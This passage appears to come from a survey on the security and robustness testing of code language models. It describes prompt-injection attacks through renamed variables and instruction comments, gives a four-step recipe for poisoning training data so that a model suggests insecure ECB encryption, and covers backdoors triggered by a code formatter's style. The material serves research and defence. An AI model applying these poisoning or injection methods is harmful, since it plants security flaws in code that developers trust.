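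Classification schemes built around code also don't clearly cover attacks that reword the request. Liu and colleagues added task descriptions to their classification because they thought earlier work had neglected the English part of the input.

Other classifications group attacks by what the attacker can access. *Security of Language Models for Code* found 40 papers on adversarial attacks, 8 on white-box attacks and 32 on black-box attacks. It defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the model's weights, training data and defences, and a black-box attacker as one who knows none of these. Some attacks fit neither definition. For example, CODA, the attack by Tian and colleagues that borrows from similar programs, needs examples from the training data but no gradients.

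*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) divides black-box attacks into those that use the model's scores and those that use only its outputs. This division leaves out attackers who never query the model, such as someone who writes a hostile rule file. XOXO, by contrast, may need thousands of queries to find one rename that works.

Classifications of attacks on agents pay more attention to how the hostile text arrives. Maloyan and Namiot describe each prompt injection in three ways:

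- Delivery route: directly in the user's prompt, indirectly through material such as a repository or web page, or through the protocol that connects an agent to its tools.
- Form: plain text, meaning conveyed through code, or another medium such as a screenshot.
- Spread: a single use, a lasting change such as an altered setting, or an attack that copies itself to other projects or agents.

Although an attack can belong to several categories, *Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives each attack one primary class out of eight, including prompt injection, poisoned memory, attacks on coding agents and supply-chain attacks. This makes attacks easier to count, but someone has to decide which part of a mixed attack mattered most.

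### Two cases that the schemes sort differently

In XOXO's demonstration, renaming `USE_RAW_QUERIES` to `RAW_QUERIES` led Copilot to write an insecure database query. Del Orbe and colleagues got a similar result with comments that openly told the model to use an insecure method. The table shows where four of the schemes would put these two attacks. Maloyan and Namiot classify XOXO themselves, and the other entries follow from each scheme's definitions.

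| Scheme | The renamed variable | The comment with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (Montreal) | Code, word | Comment, sentence |
| Mu and colleagues | Token | No clear class |
| *HogVul* | Lexical | No clear class |
| Maloyan and Namiot | Prompt injection, through meaning | Prompt injection, through text |

Three of the schemes classify the renamed variable by the edit, and the fourth classifies it by its effect. Both can mislead. Calling it a token-level change groups it with DAMP's `ttypes`, but a reviewer would probably question that name, while `RAW_QUERIES` looks ordinary. Calling it a prompt injection suggests that it contains an instruction, when it only hints that the project writes its own SQL.

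The Montreal scheme puts the comment containing an instruction in the same category as the study's unrelated comments, CodeCrash's false comments and INSEC's strings of odd tokens. However, understanding the code better would protect a model from unrelated and false comments, but not from an instruction.

Whether the model should obey the comment depends on who wrote it, and no classification based on the text can capture that. Maloyan and Namiot's delivery route comes closest because it records where the text came from, but one repository can contain comments from both trusted and untrusted people.

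### Poisoned training data and backdoors

An attacker can also tamper with the model before anyone uses it. In data poisoning, the attacker plants examples in material that someone else will use for training. In model poisoning, the attacker trains the model and passes it on. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The terms overlap. *Security of Language Models for Code* treats both kinds of poisoning as ways to create backdoors, while *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) uses "backdoor" only when the attacker adds an explicit trigger.

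Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, gave an early demonstration on models that complete Python code. One of their targets was the choice of encryption mode. The insecure mode ECB encrypts identical blocks of data identically, which reveals patterns in the original. The attack had four steps:

1. Choose the insecure suggestion, here ECB.
2. Search public code for lines where programmers choose an encryption mode.
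3. Insert such lines into copies of ordinary files, always with ECB as the choice. The researchers made 800 of these files.
4. Publish the files in repositories that are likely to become training data. About 600 stars from GitHub users were enough to put a project among the 5,000 most popular in Python.

A completion model learns to predict what comes next, so training on the planted files makes it more likely to suggest ECB at that point. Before the attack, a model based on GPT-2 never ranked ECB first among the possible encryption modes. After training on 2,800 repositories plus the planted files, it ranked ECB first in every test file, and its accuracy on other completions hardly changed. Another model, Pythia, still never ranked ECB first, although the same method often made it suggest an outdated security protocol.

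Schuster and colleagues also tried to limit the attack to a chosen project by planting files with features typical of that project. With data poisoning, GPT-2 ranked ECB first 49.5% of the time in the targeted projects, but also 22.0% of the time in other projects.

In *Poison with Style* (2026), Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues used the layout of the code as the trigger. Many developers run a formatter, a program that arranges spaces and line breaks in a fixed style. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on real scripts in five styles. They then trained it to write insecure code when the preceding code was in the style of one formatter, Yapf, and secure code otherwise. An attacker would publish this model as a safe coding assistant and wait for Yapf users to download it.

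The table shows how often the model's code had the chosen flaw on real scripts suited to that flaw.

| Flaw | Original model, Yapf style | Poisoned model, Yapf style | Poisoned model, unformatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input checks (CWE-20) | 3.4% | 90.9% | 5.8% |
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | 0.0% | 80.9% | 3.6% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 4.2% | 35.3% | 1.1% |

The rate for missing input checks with the trigger was lower on randomly chosen real scripts, at 46.8%. Poisoning also made the model worse at ordinary tasks. The abstract gives a loss of less than 5% for the version poisoned to omit input checks, but that version's pass@1 fell by 5.4 percentage points on HumanEval and 6.9 on MBPP. The version poisoned for SQL injection lost 11.6 points on HumanEval. A careful user might notice such a drop by comparing the poisoned model with the original.

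Larger models may not need more planted examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 were enough to create a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor made the models write gibberish, so one that makes them write subtle security flaws could require a different number.

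Unlike an attacker who alters inputs, a poisoner tampers with training data and can't edit the victim's prompt. Schuster and colleagues point out that the trigger therefore has to be something that already occurs in the prompt, such as a choice of encryption mode. But one successful attack can affect everyone who uses the model. *SoK*, a review of security in AI for code by Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), describes both kinds of attack on a model that detects vulnerabilities. Poisoned training data can make the model miss a whole type of flaw, while an altered input hides the flaw in one program.

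Researchers disagree about whether planted code has to work. Schuster and colleagues allowed broken programs in their files, because nobody runs training data. According to *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026), a trigger must leave the program compilable and its behaviour unchanged, or automated tools will remove it.

Some attacks are hard to classify as attacks on training or on use. *CodePoisonRAG* plants flawed examples in a collection that the model searches while it works, so the model's weights never change. Even without false comments to disguise the examples, Code Llama 13B wrote the intended flaw in 77 of 85 cases, compared with 25 of 85 when the collection contained corrected versions. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) studies backdoors made of instructions added when someone customises a model.

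A backdoor can also arise from ordinary training, without an attacker. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) looks for these natural backdoors. *Security of Language Models for Code* describes a test on models that analyse compiled programs, in which adding three machine instructions caused the wrong answer 86% of the time, although nobody had poisoned the models. Such a trigger closely resembles an adversarial change that works on many programs.

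### Which distinctions help in choosing a defence

The way to repair the damage from an attack depends largely on whether it acts during training or use. Schuster and colleagues tested fine-pruning, which removes the least active parts of a network and then trains it further on clean code. In the data-poisoned GPT-2 model, this cut how often the model ranked ECB first from 100% of cases to zero, but accuracy on other completions fell from 92.6% to 90.5%. Pythia's accuracy on other completions fell by 7 points. Fine-pruning would not address INSEC or a hostile issue, because neither puts a backdoor in the model. Conversely, telling Tran and colleagues' poisoned model to avoid the flaw had almost no effect. Deleting the planted examples repairs a poisoned search collection.

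The type of change indicates which method of cleaning the input might work:

- Names: a repair tool such as EP-Shield can replace odd names, but it would probably miss ordinary-looking ones.
- Structure: standard program analysis can delete a block under `if False`. It can't always delete an unused method safely, because other code may look the method up by name.
- Layout: a formatter can undo changes to spacing. However, Tran and colleagues found that altering parts of their trigger style only partly weakened the backdoor.
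- Wording: spelling correction helps with typos but not with false details in a well-written bug report.
- Comments: deleting them would stop INSEC and false comments, at the cost of losing useful ones. The completion service would have to do this, because INSEC's attacker may control the editor.

The attacker's goal determines how to check the generated code. Unit tests can detect ordinary errors, while insecure code calls for security tests or a scanner. If the goal is to make an agent run an unwanted command, the command may do damage before there is any code to test, so the defence has to limit what the agent can do. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of security in AI-assisted programming, found that most defences and benchmarks are still designed for assistants that only make suggestions.

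Classifying attacks by the attacker's access to the model is less useful than the number of papers that do so suggests. Keeping the weights secret doesn't stop an attacker who develops input changes on another model, and hiding token probabilities would hardly affect XOXO or INSEC.

The size of a change poorly predicts how much harm it does, so size is mostly useful as a label. It also helps in choosing training examples, because robustness to changes of one size seldom carried over to changes of another size in the Montreal group's later study.

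## How far the tests can be trusted

ReCode and XOXO both report how often altered input makes a model fail. Their figures aren't comparable because ReCode tries a few random changes on each problem, while XOXO tries hundreds or thousands of renames to find one that works. Either test can also count failures that the change didn't cause, because models sometimes fail by chance and some changes alter the task.

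### Comparing two outputs without a correct answer

Metamorphic testing checks whether two outputs of a program are related as they should be, even if nobody knows the correct output. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that computes sines. A tester may not know the sine of 0.7 but knows that sin(x) = sin(π − x). If the program gives different results for 0.7 and π − 0.7, at least one is wrong, but matching results could still both be wrong.

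For code models, the two inputs are usually a program and a rewrite that behaves the same. A model that labels programs should give both the same label. If the model writes code, the tester has to compare what the two programs it writes do. Paul and colleagues generate tests from each program and run both programs on all of them, because tests based on only one could miss extra behavior in the other. ReCode doesn't need this comparison because its problems come with unit tests that check each program separately.

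Asgari and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of metamorphic testing for code models, published between 2019 and September 2024. About 87% of the studies renamed identifiers, 65% inserted dead code and 58% changed the control flow. Fewer than 10% altered comments, which is a serious gap because the INSEC attack succeeded using a single comment. The most common tasks were finding duplicate code and naming methods (29% each), while only 9% tested code completion. Java appeared in 33 studies and JavaScript in only five.

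The review also says nobody had yet used HumanEval or MBPP for this kind of testing. ReCode had used both in 2022, so the review probably understates how much work had been done on models that write code.

### Random changes and guided searches

Random sampling estimates how often a given kind of change causes a failure. The result is only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do, because the sample may not include the worst changes. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out frequent failures, since a model that fails on 14% of variants would still pass 20 random ones in a row about one time in 20.

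A guided search can prove that a harmful change exists, but it gives little information about how common such changes are. Suppose that 5 out of 10,000 possible renames make a model fail a task. A random sample of 20 renames will include a harmful one about 1% of the time. An attacker who tries 4,000 different renames, chosen at random, will find one 92% of the time. One study could therefore correctly report that the model almost always passes, and another that attacks succeed 92% of the time.

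An attack success rate means little unless we know how many queries the attack used. A failed search for an attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, since a better search or more queries might have found one.

The results of random tests also depend on the mix of changes. In ReCode, dead code did far more harm than other syntax changes, so an average over many kinds of changes depends heavily on how many of them insert dead code. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that different kinds of changes had similar effects, as if each added noise, but it did not test code, and its finding doesn't hold for code models.

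### The distance to the nearest failure

Paul and colleagues ask how far a request can move from its original wording before the model fails. Let t be the original request and d(x, t) the distance to another wording x, according to some measure of similarity. The model fails on x if the resulting program behaves differently from the one it wrote for t. A wording is safe if the model succeeds on it and on every wording closer to t. This gives two distances:

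minimal distance to failure: Δ(t) = min { d(x, t) : the model fails on x }

maximal safe distance: ∇(t) = max { d(x, t) : x is safe }

In images the two are equal, because there is always another image in between. Wordings, like variable names, are discrete, which can leave a gap, as in this invented example:

| Wording | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the numbers in ascending order | 0 | original |
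| Sort the numbers in increasing order | 0.10 | succeeds |
| Arrange the numbers in increasing order | 0.15 | succeeds |
| Arrange the values in a rising sequence | 0.40 | fails |
| Put the values into a rising sequence | 0.55 | succeeds |

The maximal safe distance is 0.15 and the minimal distance to failure is 0.40. There is no wording in between to test. The last wording succeeds but isn't safe, because a closer one fails. If the model also succeeded on another wording at exactly 0.40, the maximal safe distance would rise to 0.40 and the gap would disappear.

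To measure these distances, the researchers replace words with similar ones and test the resulting texts in order of distance, closest first, until the model fails. They did this on 900 Java tasks with four models, all from 2023 or earlier and far weaker than current ones. The table shows average distances between vectors that represent the two texts, so higher numbers mean greater robustness.

| Model | Last success before a failure | First failure |
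|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.531 |
| Codex | 0.481 | 0.510 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.378 | 0.407 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.375 | 0.402 |

The models typically first failed after about two words were replaced with words close in meaning, and they failed sooner on more complex tasks. Gemini and Codex ranked in the top two on all ten distance measures tested, but the order of Llama 2 and Falcon depended on the measure.

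The method finds the true nearest failure only if the test includes every permitted wording up to that distance, and the experiment probably didn't include them all. The researchers considered the five nearest neighbours of each word and replaced up to five words at a time. Even their shortest description, with 11 words, has 55 pairs of words and so 55 × 25 = 1,375 versions with exactly two words replaced. The experiment used an average of only 236 paraphrases per task, so it may have missed closer failures.

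Some paraphrases also changed the request. One of the nearest neighbours of "write" was "read", and one paraphrase asked for a program to "replace a specified protagonist while another character". The researchers deliberately allowed wrong words because users make such mistakes, but a different program is sometimes a reasonable answer to the changed request.

### Failures that happen by chance

Suppose a model solves a problem in 90% of independent runs, and changing the prompt has no effect. The model would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of solving all five altered versions. Robust Pass would then be 59%, and Robust Drop would be (90 − 59) / 90, or 34%. An attacker with 20 tries would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of seeing at least one failure.

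| Altered prompts | Solves all of them | Apparent drop | At least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 34% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 86% | 88% |

A model's average score isn't enough to correct for drops caused by chance. A score of 90% could mean that the model solves each problem 90% of the time, or that it always solves nine problems out of ten and never solves the tenth, in which case chance causes no drop.

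Researchers can run the original prompt repeatedly to distinguish failures caused by the alterations from random variation. If a test uses five altered versions, they can run the original five times and count how often the model passes all five. Only a lower score on the altered versions than on the repeats is evidence that the changes did harm. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) recommends such repeats and warns that random variation can depend on how busy the service is, so runs done only at a quiet time may underestimate it.

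Guided searches need the same control, with as many runs of the original prompt as the attacker had queries. The attacker's best find should also be retested, because a search that keeps only failures will also keep accidental ones. In the example above, if a rename had succeeded only by chance, the model would fail on it again only 10% of the time. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) applied both checks to an attack on models that solve mathematics problems. Repeated sampling alone raised the failure rate, but the attack raised it further in every test, and the harmful variants still had high failure rates over five new runs.

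Another check is to count improvements as well as failures. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem on any attempt and the change is harmless, on average 9% of problems will go from right to wrong (0.9 × 0.1) and another 9% from wrong to right. An attack success rate based only on the problems the model solved at first would still be 10%. More losses than gains suggest real harm, although equal numbers can result from real effects that cancel out. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), which tests models that write checks for hardware designs, reports both numbers. Of the 30 losses inspected in the study, 28 were genuine errors and two were answers in the wrong format.

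Chance could also explain part of the result in Paul and colleagues' experiment. Their search stopped after an average of 14 to 15 queries per task. It would also stop after about 14 queries on average if the model gave a different program 7% of the time, whatever the wording. Running the original requests repeatedly would show how much of the measured distance comes from the wording.

### What fixed decoding can repair

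Many researchers set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. This removes most of the random variation, but differences in how the hardware schedules calculations can still change the output. Paleyes and colleagues used a temperature of zero and got nearly identical programs from repeated prompts in their main tests, but not on the tasks they had invented themselves. Some models don't let users choose a temperature, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 is one of them. In that paper's three identical runs, GPT-5's overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid answers varied for 10 of the 43 requirements. A stable average can therefore hide changes in the results for individual problems, on which Robust Pass depends.

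Even when a model's output is perfectly repeatable, a failure may not be due to the particular kind of edit being tested. If two tokens are almost equally probable, any small edit may change which one comes first, and the rest of the program with it. The edit did cause that failure, but an unrelated edit might have done the same. Liu and colleagues in Montreal repeated their experiments three times on two models and got identical results. This shows that their measurements were repeatable, but not that the models failed because of the particular kind of change. A control with trivial edits, such as an extra space at the end of the prompt, would help to separate the effect of that kind of change from the effect of any edit at all.

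Fixed decoding also doesn't make scores comparable when tests use different numbers of variants, since the performance drop in ReCode grew with each variant added. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) recommends five variants as a compromise between computation and coverage.

Security tests also need repeats. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) has each model write three independent C++ programs per task to check whether a model's rate of insecure code is stable or an accident of one sample.

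### Whether the changes preserved the meaning

Researchers often reuse published transformations without checking them again. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, tried 39 from four publications on C and C++ functions, inspecting up to 20 results for each. They found that 23 of the 39 could change what the code did. In a simplified version of one example, the transformation moves the definition of a variable into a loop:

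```c
/* before */
int i;
for (i = 0; i < 3; i++) load(i);
for (i = 0; i < 3; i++) save(i);

/* after */
for (int i = 0; i < 3; i++) load(i);
for (i = 0; i < 3; i++) save(i);
```

In the new version, `i` exists only inside the first loop, so the second loop no longer compiles. A model that classified this code as defective would be right, but a robustness test would count its answer as an error.

The result shows that a transformation that is safe on one set of programs needs a new check on another. It doesn't mean that 59% of altered programs in published studies are faulty. Hort and colleagues rejected a transformation after one bad result, and some of the faults arose because they applied transformations to code that the developers hadn't planned for, such as functions containing assembly language. Compiling the altered programs and running their tests, as Mahmud and colleagues did for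 three projects, would catch many faults with little effort.

English text has no such check. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 metamorphic tests of language models on ordinary text. Only about 62% of the 937 apparent failures that the researchers inspected were real. According to *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), the most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input. Rerunning failed tests didn't help to identify false alarms, because they recurred about as often as real failures. A model that correctly follows a changed request will keep giving an answer that differs from its answer to the original request.

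Stricter rules for what may change reduce false alarms but can also cause tests to miss real weaknesses. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe this trade-off in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* and suggest that experts or several different models check each rule before use. The text-altering tool *perturber* (2026) provides 68 standard changes so that different studies can apply the same ones. It also measures how well each change preserves meaning, and this check exposed two faults in the tool.

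### Incomplete tests and memorised problems

Even when a change is valid, a wrong answer may pass the tests. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks. They ran these tests on the developers' fix and on coding agents' patches, and investigated any differences in the results. In one task, a function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing data. The original test removed values from both inputs at once, so it passed a patch that crashed when only one input had missing values.

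The researchers found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. They also fixed the software that reads the test results, because it had misread some test names. These corrections exposed 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had counted as correct and changed the ranks of 24% of the leaderboard entries for SWE-bench Verified. A robustness study that alters a repository and uses the same tests can miss a failure if the alteration leads an agent to write a wrong patch that the tests accept.

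Testing on public problems causes a different error, because the model may have seen the answers in training. Suppose it has memorised 20 of 100 problems and can solve 60% of any set without memory. It will solve 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 of the originals. If altering the prompts stops the model from recognising the memorised problems but makes nothing harder, it will solve 60, a relative drop of about 12%. That drop comes entirely from lost recall, since the model's ability to work out solutions hasn't changed. Conversely, a model that still recognises a problem after a variable is renamed may look robust on a task it couldn't have solved without memory.

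Asgari and colleagues recommend metamorphic tests to detect inflated scores on public problems. But a drop in score on these tests could mean either that the model has memorised the answers or that it is easily confused. Problems written after the model's training help to distinguish the two, since the model can't have memorised them. Zheng and colleagues suggest generating new problems from abstract templates and writing the tests with a model from a different family to the one being evaluated, because related models may share training data and blind spots.

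### What a robustness study should report

Asgari and colleagues found more than 60 names for measures in their 45 studies, many of them in only one or two papers. To make two studies comparable, each should state:

- the exact changes, ideally with the code that makes them, and how many preserved the meaning when someone checked;
- whether the researchers chose the changes at random, by fixed rules or through a search, and how many queries each search could use;
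- the number of altered versions per problem, and whether the model had to solve all of them;
- the results of an equal number of runs on the original prompts;
- the original score, the number of answers that got worse and the number that got better, with confidence intervals and the formula for any combined score;
- the model version, temperature, full prompt and date, plus the scaffold and its tools if the model worked as an agent;
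- the tests or scanner that judged the answers, and, for security, whether the same programs also had to work;
- where the problems came from, and whether they were public before the model's training ended.
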